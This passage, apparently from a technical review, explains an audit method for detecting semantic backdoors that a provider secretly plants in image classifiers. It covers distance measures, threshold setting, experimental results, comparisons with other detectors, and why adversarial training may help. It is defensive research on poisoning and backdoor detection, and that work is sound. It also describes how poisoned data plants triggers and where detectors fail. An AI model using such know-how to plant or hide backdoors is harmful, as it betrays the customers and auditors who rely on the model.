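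Cosine distance also ignores overall scale. Logits of (5, 1, 0) and (10, 2, 0) have a distance of zero, although the model that produced the second set is more confident. This is probably useful here, because a model can be more confident on every picture without containing a backdoor.

### Combining the differences

The auditor now has one distance for each picture and needs to combine them into a single distance between the two models. Berta and colleagues tried the average, the median, the maximum and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the distances spread around their average.

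To continue the invented example, suppose the auditor compares two models on ten pictures. On nine of them the distance is 0.03, and on the tenth it is 0.96.

| Method | All ten at 0.03 | Nine at 0.03, one at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Maximum | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.28 |

The models could easily disagree on only a few of the inverted inputs. If the returned model has ten classes and the provider poisoned one, only ten of the 100 pictures come from the poisoned class. If those ten have distances of 0.96 and the other ninety have distances of 0.03, the median is still 0.03, as if the models agreed on everything. The standard deviation rises from 0 to about 0.28, so it reflects the rare disagreement.

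The maximum reacts even more strongly, but it depends on a single picture. Two clean models may disagree sharply about one blurred photograph, and thousands of test pictures will probably include several like it. The standard deviation uses every picture and still gives large differences extra weight, because it squares them.

However, the standard deviation can miss a backdoor that affects every picture equally. If a backdoor raised the distance on all ten pictures from 0.03 to 0.30, the average would rise tenfold but the standard deviation would remain zero. A semantic backdoor is unlikely to have such a uniform effect, and Berta and colleagues found the standard deviation a robust choice overall. An auditor could also compute the average with almost no extra computation, but it should decide beforehand which measure will determine the verdict.

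### Computing the score

After these steps, the auditor has a distance $d$ between the returned model and each clean model in the pool. The returned model's score is the median of these distances. For any model $\theta$, with $M$ standing for the set of clean models, the score is

$$s(\theta) = \mathrm{median}\,\{\, d(\theta, \theta_i) : \theta_i \in M,\ \theta_i \neq \theta \,\}$$

This median is over models, whereas the one in the previous table was over pictures. It limits the influence of any unusual clean model. With 14 clean models, the returned model's score is halfway between the seventh and eighth smallest distances.

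The auditor scores every model in the pool the same way. The condition $\theta_i \neq \theta$ stops the auditor from comparing a clean model with itself, which would add a distance of zero and make the clean scores slightly too low. Each clean model's score therefore uses 13 distances, and each poisoned model's score uses 14.

The formula leaves out distances to the auditor's own poisoned models. The provider may have attacked a different class with a different trigger, so there is little reason to expect its model to resemble those models. The auditor needs them only to set the threshold.

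### Setting the threshold

The auditor judges a model clean if its score is at or below the threshold, and poisoned if its score is above it. It tries different thresholds on the pool and looks for the one that maximises Youden's J:

$$J = \text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} - 1$$

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned models that the auditor judges poisoned, and the true negative rate is the share of clean models that the auditor judges clean. A threshold that separates the two kinds perfectly gives J = 1. With 14 models of each kind, each misjudged model lowers J by 1/14, or about 0.07.

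Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls the same quantity informedness and explains it as the probability that a bet rests on knowledge rather than a guess. A gambler with a J of 0 breaks even in the long run at fair odds, while one with a J of 1 wins every time.

Unlike accuracy, J does not depend on the share of poisoned models. In a pool of 90 clean models and 10 poisoned ones, an auditor who judged every model clean would have 90 percent accuracy but a J of zero, because the true positive rate would be 0 and the true negative rate would be 1. In a pool with equal numbers of both, accuracy is (J + 1)/2.

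A second invented example shows how the auditor chooses the threshold. Four clean models score 0.10, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.16, and four poisoned models score 0.15, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.30. No threshold separates the two groups completely, because the poisoned model at 0.15 scores lower than the clean model at 0.16. The table shows the ranges of thresholds with a J of at least 0.5. Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end.

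| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 to 0.13 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.13 to 0.15 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 to 0.16 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.16 to 0.22 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.22 to 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

Two threshold ranges tie at J = 0.75, with midpoints of 0.14 and 0.19. Berta and colleagues set the threshold at the midpoint of the best range and break ties by choosing the higher midpoint, which here is 0.19. If the returned model scores 0.17, the auditor judges it clean, but would have judged it poisoned with a threshold of 0.14.

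The tie rule favours the provider, since a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and possibly more misses. J weights the two error rates equally, so an auditor who considers one kind of error worse can maximise a different measure.

Setting the threshold at the midpoint between two neighbouring scores avoids a small bias. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020) explain in *cutpointr*, a paper on software for choosing such thresholds, that every value between the two scores gives the same result on the sample. A program that always picks an observed score puts the threshold at one end of that range, so it is systematically too high or too low. The bias matters most in small samples.

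A larger problem is that the best threshold on a small sample depends heavily on which models are in it. Suppose the auditor in the example had not trained the clean model that scored 0.16. The remaining clean models all score 0.13 or lower and the poisoned ones 0.15 or higher, so the threshold falls from 0.19 to 0.14. A returned model that scores 0.17 would then count as poisoned instead of clean.

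Thiele and Hirschfeld measured this problem in simulations with samples of 30 to 1,000. When the scores followed a normal distribution, choosing the threshold with the highest J in the sample was among the least accurate methods. Its error with 1,000 observations was about as large as the error of a method designed for normal distributions with only 30 observations. The auditor's pool of 28 is slightly smaller than the smallest sample they tried. However, the best possible J in their simulations was at most 0.8, and the choice of threshold should matter less when the gap between clean and poisoned scores is wide.

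Choosing the threshold this way also inflates J, because the auditor measures J on the same models it used to choose the threshold. To avoid this in their experiments, Berta and colleagues set aside one model at a time, chose the threshold using the others, and judged the model they had set aside. An auditor can do the same with its own pool before it places a test order.

The auditor can also make the threshold more stable by bootstrapping, which did well in Thiele and Hirschfeld's simulations with small samples. The auditor draws 28 models at random from its pool, allowing repeats, and finds the best threshold for that selection. It does this many times and uses the average of the thresholds. This requires no further training, because the auditor already has all the scores.

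## How well did the test separate clean models from backdoored ones?

The test was accurate on the two main datasets when the provider made no attempt to hide the backdoor. With ordinary test images as the distance test set, it judged at least 26 of 28 models correctly in every pool, and all 28 in three of the four adversarially trained pools. It did much worse on two other datasets, where Berta and colleagues tried only ordinary training.

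### Design of the experiment

Berta and colleagues trained all the models themselves and treated one at a time as if a provider had returned it.

The evaluation used three pools of ResNet-18 classifiers for each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. One pool had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, respectively. Each pool had 14 clean models and 14 with a single backdoor.

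Each verdict used a threshold based on the other 27 models in the pool. A poisoned model's trigger was usually new to the auditor, but it came from the same set of categories as the auditor's own examples.

The backdoors were also large. For CIFAR-10, Berta and colleagues added all 2,500 training pictures from one of the CIFAR-100 groups to a class that had 5,000, so the attacked class grew by half even before they added generated images for adversarial training. The results don't show whether the test would detect a backdoor planted with far fewer pictures.

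The backdoors often spread beyond the category that the provider had chosen. When Berta and colleagues showed the poisoned models pictures from other foreign categories, the models also assigned many of these to the poisoned class. An auditor might therefore detect a fruit backdoor with pictures of furniture, but this is untested because none of the five distance test sets contains foreign photographs. Simply counting how many such pictures a model assigns to each class could cause false alarms, because clean models also assign many foreign pictures to some classes.

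### Results on the two main datasets

The table gives Youden's J for the settings Berta and colleagues chose (cosine distance of logits, combined by standard deviation). The number of correct verdicts out of 28 is in brackets.

| Distance test set | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, 4/255 | Imagenette, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
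| Test | 0.86 (26) | 1.00 (28) | 1.00 (28) | 0.86 (26) | 1.00 (28) | 0.86 (26) |
| Adversarial | 0.86 (26) | 1.00 (28) | 1.00 (28) | 0.71 (24) | 1.00 (28) | 0.86 (26) |
| Inverted | 0.86 (26) | 0.86 (26) | 0.86 (26) | 0.79 (25) | 0.86 (26) | 0.86 (26) |
| Training | 0.79 (25) | 0.86 (26) | 0.93 (27) | 0.71 (24) | 0.64 (23) | 0.71 (24) |
| Random | 0.79 (25) | 0.64 (23) | 0.64 (23) | 0.50 (21) | 0.29 (18) | 0.43 (20) |

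An auditor who guessed would get 14 models right on average and 26 or more right less than twice in a million attempts, so the test clearly detects something. Even random noise exposed most of the backdoors in the ordinary CIFAR-10 pool, so the backdoors must change the models' outputs on pictures unrelated to the trigger.

The evidence for adversarial training is weaker. With test images, it raised the number of correct verdicts from 26 to 28 on CIFAR-10 at both budgets and on Imagenette at the smaller budget. At the larger budget, the Imagenette count was 26 again. A difference of two models could easily be luck. If adversarial training had no effect, two errors split at random between an ordinary pool and an adversarial pool would both land in the ordinary pool about a quarter of the time.

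On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained models also learned from a million generated images and trained for much longer, and either of these changes could have made the clean models more alike. Training an ordinary pool of CIFAR-10 models with the same extra images and schedule would show whether they did. The Imagenette comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training better, because the main other change was a larger batch size.

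Inverted inputs never did better than test images in these six pools. Berta and colleagues recommend inverted inputs because they worked best against a provider that tries to evade the test. Their results may be weaker here because there are only 100 of them, compared with 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10. An auditor who isn't worried about evasion can use test images and skip generating inverted inputs.

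### Choosing the settings on the same models

Berta and colleagues tried all 100 combinations of settings on four of the six pools, chose the distance and the method of combining that worked best overall, and reported results for all six. They left each model out when setting its threshold, but the models in those four pools still influenced the choice of settings, so some of the reported accuracy may be due to luck.

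Luck probably played only a small part, since many combinations of settings reached a J of 1.00. The search also left out two pools, CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and Imagenette at 8/255. With test images, the chosen settings gave the correct verdict on 54 of the 56 models in these pools. This is better evidence than the other four pools provide, although the two pools apparently reused the same poisoned training sets.

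A stricter design would withhold some models from the researchers until they had fixed every setting. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began in 2020, worked this way. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes a competition in which the organisers evaluated detectors on withheld data.

Berta and colleagues came closest to this when they studied the size of the pool. They trained 72 more Imagenette models at 4/255, which gave them 50 clean and 50 poisoned ones, and set aside ten of each as a test set. They drew 500 random pools of each size from the rest, with sizes ranging from two to 40 models of each kind, and used each pool to judge the same 20 test models. Beyond the smallest pools, adding models did not significantly improve the best performance. An auditor with a limited budget would therefore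 do better to spend it on a separate test set than on a larger pool.

### Comparison with other detectors

Berta and colleagues ran six existing tools on the same pools. The table gives each tool's J, for the best version where they tried several. A dash means they reported no result.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, 4/255 | Imagenette, 8/255 |
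|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance test with test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ex-Ray | – | – | – | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| DFTND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | – |

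ModelDiff was the strongest competitor, and the only one of the six that also compares the returned model with clean ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed it to detect whether one model was built from another, for example by copying or compressing it. When it replaced Berta and colleagues' own distance, it judged 18 of 28 Imagenette models correctly after ordinary training, 25 after adversarial training at 4/255 and 23 at 8/255. This may be the best evidence in these experiments that adversarial training helps, because the gain is larger than the one with test images and comes from a distance that other researchers designed.

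K-Arm searches for an abnormally small trigger. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explicitly excludes large triggers from the attacks K-Arm is meant to detect. The fruit backdoor has no small trigger, because the whole picture activates it.

DFTND, introduced in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), also needs only the model. It starts with arbitrary images or noise and searches for a small change that strongly activates the neurons just before the logits. If this change raises the logit of one class abnormally, DFTND reports a backdoor. In the paper's own tests, it separated clean models from models backdoored with stamped triggers almost perfectly. But in Berta and colleagues' experiment, it classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean, because the highest score was 14.22 and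 the default threshold is 100.

Liu, Shen and colleagues designed Ex-Ray to reduce false alarms. In *EX-RAY* (2021), they point out that a bird's beak pasted onto a picture of another species can act as a trigger in a clean model. Ex-Ray takes a trigger that another scanner has found and compares its effect on the network's neurons with the normal differences between the two classes. If the two are similar, Ex-Ray dismisses the trigger as natural. It can't help when the first scanner finds no useful trigger, and a foreign category has no original class to compare with the poisoned one.

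*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines single pictures instead of models. It multiplies all the pixel values of a picture by numbers such as 3, 5 and 7, and checks whether the model still gives the same label. Pictures that contain a trigger tend to keep their label, while ordinary pictures tend to lose it. The auditor has no backdoor pictures to examine, so Berta and colleagues combined the scores of many pictures into one score for the model. SCALE-UP's low results are therefore unsurprising, and they are weak evidence of how well it detects pictures that contain triggers.

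SODA is the only one of the six designed mainly for semantic backdoors. Sun and colleagues slightly raise the value of each neuron in the last hidden layer, measure the effect on every class, and look for a class with an unusual pattern of effects. They made no errors on their own 14 poisoned and seven clean models, but their backdoors made models mislabel a rare part of an existing class, such as green cars. On foreign categories, SODA did little better than chance except at 8/255, where it classified 23 of 28 models correctly.

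Sun and colleagues also ran K-Arm and Ex-Ray on their models. K-Arm reported a backdoor in seven of the 14 poisoned models, but named the wrong classes each time. It also reported backdoors in three of the seven clean models, which gives it a J of 0.07. Ex-Ray put the probability of a backdoor above 60 percent for nine of the poisoned models and below 50 percent for every other model. With a cut-off of 50 percent, its J would be 0.64, much higher than its 0.21 on Imagenette. Ex-Ray can therefore find some semantic backdoors, probably because green cars do have an original class.

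The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other detectors. The auditor in the distance test has the complete clean dataset and 27 models it already knows to be clean or backdoored. K-Arm, DFTND, SODA and Ex-Ray need only the suspicious model and at most a small set of clean pictures. Berta and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the pool for their own test, ModelDiff and SCALE-UP, but used default settings for K-Arm, DFTND and Ex-Ray. DFTND's J of zero means only that every score was below the default threshold of 100. The poisoned models could still have scored higher than the clean ones, and a threshold fitted to the pool would have shown whether they did.

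An auditor with a reference pool can run any of these tools on the pool and set a new threshold. Reese and colleagues found that techniques developed for one domain, such as images, often fail in another, such as language. These results suggest that techniques developed for one kind of backdoor also often fail on another, so an auditor should check each tool on its own poisoned models before relying on it.

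### Other architectures and datasets

Berta and colleagues also tested three other architectures on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on two other datasets. The other architectures were WideResNet and ConvNeXt V2, which are convolutional networks like ResNet-18, and ViT, a vision transformer that divides a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The other datasets were Imagewoof, which contains ten dog breeds from ImageNet, and the faces of 100 people from VGGFace2. All of these models had ordinary training.

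| Architecture and dataset | Test | Adversarial | Training | Inverted | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| ConvNeXt V2, CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-18, Imagewoof | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-18, VGGFace2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.07 | −0.43 |

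The other architectures, WideResNet and ViT, reached a J of 1.00 with test images and no adversarial training, matching the best ResNet-18 result. An auditor concerned only with providers that don't try to evade the test might get the same accuracy with less computation by using a ViT trained normally.

The results on the other datasets are much less reassuring. On Imagewoof, the test classified only 20 of 28 models correctly using test images, and 25 using adversarial images. The dog breeds are hard to tell apart, and the models were only 78 percent accurate, so the clean models may have disagreed more. But low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the ViT models were only 82 percent accurate and the test made no errors on them.

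The face classifier's backdoor made it identify an additional person as one of the 100 it knew. This trigger is much closer to the classifier's real task than fruit is to classifying animals and vehicles. The training images worked best, with 24 correct verdicts. Inverted inputs gave only 15, about as many as guessing would. Berta and colleagues suggest that the lack of adversarial training may be the cause, but they didn't test this.

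The number of classes may also matter. If the ten inverted inputs for the poisoned class each have a distance of 0.96 and all the other inputs have a distance of 0.03, the standard deviation falls from about 0.28 with ten classes to about 0.09 with 100. The smaller figure is easier to mistake for the normal variation between clean models. If this is the cause, adversarial training alone might not solve the problem. The auditor could instead compute the distance separately for each class and use the largest.

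Berta and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of dataset because the authority can choose a suitable distance test set for each one. However, after ordinary training, the best set was different for Imagenette, Imagewoof and VGGFace2, and it is hard to see how an auditor could have predicted which would work best. An auditor who uses its own pool of models to pick the best of five sets should confirm the choice on models not used to make it. Ordering a model for a task on which the test already works, such as CIFAR-10, is simpler.

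Adversarial training has been tested on a much narrower range of models and datasets than the method as a whole. In the experiments without evasion, all the adversarially trained models were ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 or Imagenette. Nobody has shown that adversarial training would make the test work on faces or dog breeds, or that it would keep the results perfect with ViT.

### Poisoning every class

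Berta and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models in which each of the ten classes had its own foreign category, to check that a single backdoor is harder to detect than backdoors in every class. The attack success rate averaged 86 percent after ordinary training and 70 percent after adversarial training at 8/255.

The test then separated clean and poisoned models perfectly in both pools, with every distance test set except random noise. SODA had a J of only 0.14 and 0.21, because it is designed to find one class that differs from the rest. These results support the decision to focus on single-class backdoors as the harder case.

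### Later work

There seems to be no independent replication yet. The closest later study is *CLIP-Inspector* by Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in which a provider also trains a model for a customer and secretly adds a backdoor. The provider adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by training a small additional network. The customer then sends the adapted model to an outside auditor.

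Jindal and colleagues' auditor doesn't need a reference pool. For each class, it takes 1,000 unrelated photographs and searches for one faint pattern, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255, that makes the model assign them all to that class. It reports a backdoor if one class is unusually easy to reach this way. The method classified 47 of 50 models correctly. But all the backdoors were triggered by adding patterns to the image or distorting it, so the study doesn't test whether an auditor can find a semantic backdoor. It also doesn't involve asking the provider for adversarial training.

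## Why ask for adversarial training rather than ordinary training?

Berta and colleagues recommend adversarial training because their test made fewer errors on models trained that way, but they offer no theory to explain why. The improvement was small enough that much of it could be due to chance. An auditor using another dataset or architecture therefore needs some reason to expect the same benefit.

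Research on adversarially trained networks suggests several possible reasons. Adversarial training might make clean models more alike, strengthen the backdoor, or make it easier to see in inverted inputs. Poisoned data might also raise the loss during training. None of these explanations fits all the results, and adversarial training removes some backdoors.

The test works when the poisoned models score well above the clean ones, compared with the normal variation in scores. A simple measure of this is

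$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{average poisoned score} - \text{average clean score}}{\text{typical spread of the scores}}$$

Suppose that after ordinary training the average distance is 0.20 for poisoned models and 0.12 for clean ones, with a spread of 0.04, which gives a separation of 2. The separation would rise to 4 if adversarial training halved the spread or raised the poisoned average to 0.28. But if adversarial training made all the models more alike, halving every distance, the separation would still be 2. To increase the separation, it has to draw the clean models together more than it draws the poisoned models toward them.

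Berta and colleagues report error rates and Youden's J but not the underlying distances, so their results don't show whether the clean scores moved closer together or the poisoned scores moved away. Anyone who reruns their published code could compare the distances after each kind of training, which would probably rule out some of the explanations.

### More similar clean models

An adversarially trained network has to give the same answer when an image changes slightly, so it can't rely on faint patterns that such changes destroy. This leaves fewer ways to do the task well, so two networks that start from different random weights may end up using the same features.

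Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) found evidence for this across architectures in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*. Their method compares only the features a network uses. By this measure, networks of different architectures were less similar than earlier research had suggested, but they became more similar as their robustness (resistance to small changes to the input) increased. Jones writes in *a better index of similarity*, a summary of the work, that an architecture that became more robust also became more similar to every other architecture.

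The experiment closest to an auditor's reference pool is by Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They trained pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, and measured whether both models ignored the same changes to an image:

1. They took an ordinary image and recorded how the first model represented it internally.
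2. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the first model represented the noise in almost the same way as the ordinary image. The result is a "matched image", which may look nothing like the original to a person.
3. They showed both images to the second model and measured how similar its two representations were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The similarity was 0.56 or 0.61 after ordinary training, depending on which model came first, and 0.93 or 0.94 after adversarial training. The two models gave the same label to 35 to 52 percent of the matched images after ordinary training, and to about 90 percent after adversarial training.

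On ordinary images, however, the two models' representations were already very similar after ordinary training (0.967) and slightly less similar after adversarial training (0.937). Adversarial training therefore made the models more similar in what they ignore, but not in how they represent ordinary images.

Nanda and colleagues also compared an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one and found that the two models' similarity on ordinary images was only 0.536. An auditor who requests adversarial training must therefore train the reference pool adversarially too.

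*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested the idea on more datasets and measured whether models gave the same labels. Average agreement fell on ordinary images as the perturbation budget rose, but it increased on matched images for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The internal representations of ordinary images became more similar on ImageNet, but three of the four similarity measures showed no clear trend on CIFAR-10 or on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

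These findings fit poorly with the audit results. If they carried over directly, adversarial training should have helped most with inverted inputs and least with ordinary test images, but the verdicts from test images improved slightly and those from inverted inputs barely improved.

This may be partly because the images were generated differently. A matched image reproduces a model's representation of a real photograph, whereas Berta and colleagues' procedure searches for a representation unlike the real examples of a class. Nanda and colleagues also generated matched images that changed the second model's representation as much as possible. Similarity on these images was below 0.1 after both ordinary and adversarial training, so two clean, adversarially trained models can still differ greatly on images chosen to separate them. Inverted inputs aren't chosen that way, but they are unusual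 by design, so clean models may still differ on them.

The results on ordinary images are also hard to compare. Klabunde and colleagues compared labels across several architectures, while the auditor compares logits within one architecture. Adversarial training lowers accuracy, so two models can disagree about labels more often. The budgets also differ. Klabunde and colleagues limited the overall size of an alteration (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel value. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an overall size of about 1.7, which exceeds their largest CIFAR-10 budget of 1.

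The explanation fits ModelDiff better. It compares models' responses to altered inputs, and on Imagenette it gained more from adversarial training than the main test did. If clean models learn to ignore the same alterations, their responses should become more alike, which should make a poisoned model easier to recognise.

Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreements on ordinary images to the final layer. They replaced this layer in adversarially trained ImageNet models and trained the new one for 30 passes through the data. The models then agreed more often, although they became less accurate and lost some robustness. Pairs that included a ResNet-18, the architecture in most of the audit experiments, did not agree more often because the ResNet-18's accuracy with the new layer was low.

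This matters to an auditor because the logits come from the final layer. Some of the normal variation between clean models may arise there, and retraining that layer in every model on the agreed data might reduce it. But retraining could also make a poisoned model look cleaner, since the link between fruit and "horse" may lie partly in the same layer. An auditor could try the retraining on its own pool, because training one layer takes little compute.

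### A stronger backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a network much more likely to learn a backdoor. They put a small sticker on 5 percent of the training images, all correctly labeled and from the attacker's target class. They then measured how often the sticker made the network assign images from other classes to the target class.

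| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 98.8% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 79.3% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 55.5% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

The effect was even larger when the attack was weaker. With the sticker on only 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, the success rate rose from 15.2 to 88.9 percent. With a sticker the size of a single pixel, it rose from 31.1 to 69.8 percent.

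Weng and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of features a network can use. Many images contain faint patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person. An ordinary network can learn these patterns, so it is less likely to rely on the sticker. Adversarial training makes the patterns unreliable, because a small alteration can remove or reverse them. A sticker is much harder to hide by changing each pixel value by 8/255, and during training it appears only on images of one class. The adversarially trained network is therefore more likely to rely on it.

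As evidence, Weng and colleagues show which pixels influenced each network's prediction for one clean image and one poisoned image. The adversarially trained network relied more on shapes that a person would recognise. One NeurIPS reviewer considered this explanation too weak because it rested on an image example rather than a systematic investigation. The meta-reviewer also questioned whether "trade-off" was the right description, and suggested presenting the result more simply, as evidence that robust networks use different features and therefore pick up triggers that are consistent with a class (NeurIPS meta-review, 2020).

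Some of the paper's results don't fit the explanation well. Weng and colleagues describe one trigger, which only removed the blue from a small area, as a non-robust feature. Adversarial training should have made the network less likely to learn it, but its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5 to 72.4 percent. Adding layers that remove noise from the network's internal features raised the success rate of the ordinary sticker to 99.6 percent on CIFAR-10, even though these layers alone gave the network no resistance to adversarial examples. Adversarial training therefore does seem to strengthen these backdoors, but the reason is uncertain.

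It probably doesn't explain the audit results. A network can ignore the sticker on a correctly labelled horse, because the rest of the picture also shows a horse. If a pear is labelled "horse", the network has to learn something about the pear to predict that label. The semantic backdoors already worked about 90 percent of the time after ordinary training, so they had little room to become stronger.

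The success rate may even have fallen. After adversarial training, it stayed close to the models' accuracy, which is usually lower than after ordinary training. In the models with a backdoor in every class, the average success rate fell by 16 percentage points and accuracy fell by 13.

Even if adversarial training doesn't make a backdoor work more often, it could make the backdoor affect the model's other outputs more strongly. Adversarial training on poisoned data also trains the model on slightly altered pictures of fruit, which might change its outputs on a wider range of pictures. Measuring the distances between clean and poisoned models would show whether it does.

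Adversarial training might also help an auditor detect smaller attacks than those in the audit experiments. If a provider added only a few dozen foreign pictures, ordinary training might produce a weak backdoor and adversarial training a much stronger one, as happened with the stickers. An auditor could test this by training poisoned models both ways with fewer and fewer foreign pictures.

### Clearer inverted inputs

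The auditor generates inverted inputs by following the model's gradients. In an ordinary network, small changes that look like noise can have a large effect, so the search can succeed without producing anything recognisable. An adversarially trained network is less sensitive to such changes, so the search has to make larger ones that a person can often see.

Klabunde and colleagues illustrate the difference by starting from a photograph instead of noise and altering it to match the network's representation of a target image from another class. With an ordinary ImageNet network, the finished image looked almost the same as the starting photograph, but with an adversarially trained network, it contained visible parts of the target image, such as the fins and texture of a fish.

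The same effect can help reconstruct a trigger. Weng and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a complex watermark, then retrained the network to ignore the reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the watermark's success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network, and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training may not account for the whole difference, because the ordinary network had learned from wrongly labelled poisoned images and the adversarially trained one from correctly labelled images.

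*Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models* (2020) presents a detector specifically for adversarially trained networks. The detector reduces data about the model to a few dimensions and looks for clusters that indicate a backdoor. It accurately identified backdoored models on three datasets, including CIFAR-10, though the triggers were patterns in the image rather than foreign categories.

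The fruit-like pictures for the poisoned "horse" class came from a model that Berta and colleagues had trained adversarially at 8/255. We would expect this if adversarial training makes a semantic backdoor easier to see. However, the paper shows no inverted inputs from an ordinarily trained model with the same backdoor, so that model might have produced fruit too.

More importantly, clearer pictures didn't lead to better verdicts. If this explanation were the main one, adversarial training should have helped more with inverted inputs than with any other distance test set, but it hardly helped with them at all.

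The procedure for making the pictures may already provide much of the benefit of adversarial training. It uses an untrained generator that favours natural-looking pictures, which should reduce the problem of noise in ordinary networks. Berta and colleagues tried inversion without the generator, but only on adversarially trained models. Repeating the comparison on ordinary models would show whether the generator and adversarial training have the same effect.

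An inverted input can also reveal the fruit backdoor without resembling fruit, because backdoored models often assign other foreign pictures to the poisoned classes too. Even a picture with no recognisable content might activate the poisoned class and cause a large disagreement with clean models. Clearer pictures would still help a person who inspects them for clues about the trigger.

Adversarial training could make a bigger difference for models where inverted inputs did badly after ordinary training. For ConvNeXt V2 and the face classifiers, inverted inputs did little or no better than guessing. Adversarially training these models would test the explanation more thoroughly than doing so with the ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, where inverted inputs already did well.

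### A higher training loss

Adversarial training may reveal poisoned data before anyone examines the finished model. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) considers an honest trainer who receives a dataset that someone else may have poisoned. Each poisoned example is an ordinary image with a small mark and the wrong label.

Suppose the dataset contains a handwritten 7 with the label 7, and another 7 with a faint X in the corner and the label 0. Adversarial training requires the network to assign the label 7 to the unmarked image and to every slightly altered version of it. If the X is within the perturbation budget, one of these versions contains the X, but the poisoned example requires the label 0 for that version. The network can't satisfy both requirements, so some of the loss remains.

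Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for tasks with two classes. They assume the trainer knows which marks are possible, can find the network with the lowest adversarial loss, and has enough data. Under these assumptions, the trainer either gets a network that the backdoor doesn't affect or sees a loss high enough to reject the dataset.

The experiment used MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results of adversarial training when the attacker's label was 0. The loss is the share of images the network got wrong after a PGD attack.

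| Poisoned share of training data | Loss on training images | Loss on clean test images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0% |
| 15% | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.19 | 5% |

With ordinary training, the network misclassified about 1 percent of the unaltered training images at every level of poisoning, and the backdoor always worked. An auditor therefore could not have detected the backdoor from the ordinary training error.

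The loss rose after adversarial training because the network failed to learn the backdoor. If it gets 9 percent of the clean images wrong under attack and all of the poisoned ones, and a share $\alpha$ of the data is poisoned, the expected loss is

$$0.09\,(1-\alpha) + \alpha$$

This gives 0.14, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.36 for the four levels of poisoning, which is close to what Manoj and Blum measured.

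A foreign category creates no such conflict, so the semantic backdoors kept working after adversarial training. The poisoned pictures therefore probably raised the loss much less than the marked digits did.

An auditor also has to rely on the provider to report the training loss, and a dishonest provider can calculate it on the agreed images alone. The auditor can measure the returned model's adversarial loss, but only on images the auditor has. In Manoj and Blum's experiment, the loss on clean test images hardly changed until 30 percent of the training data was poisoned. An unexpectedly high loss in the provider's training log would be a reason to investigate, but a normal loss would be very weak evidence of honesty.

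### Backdoors that adversarial training erases

Adversarial training almost completely removed the backdoor in the MNIST experiment, but Weng and colleagues found that it made backdoors stronger. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that either can happen, depending on the trigger, the perturbation budget and the kind of alteration.

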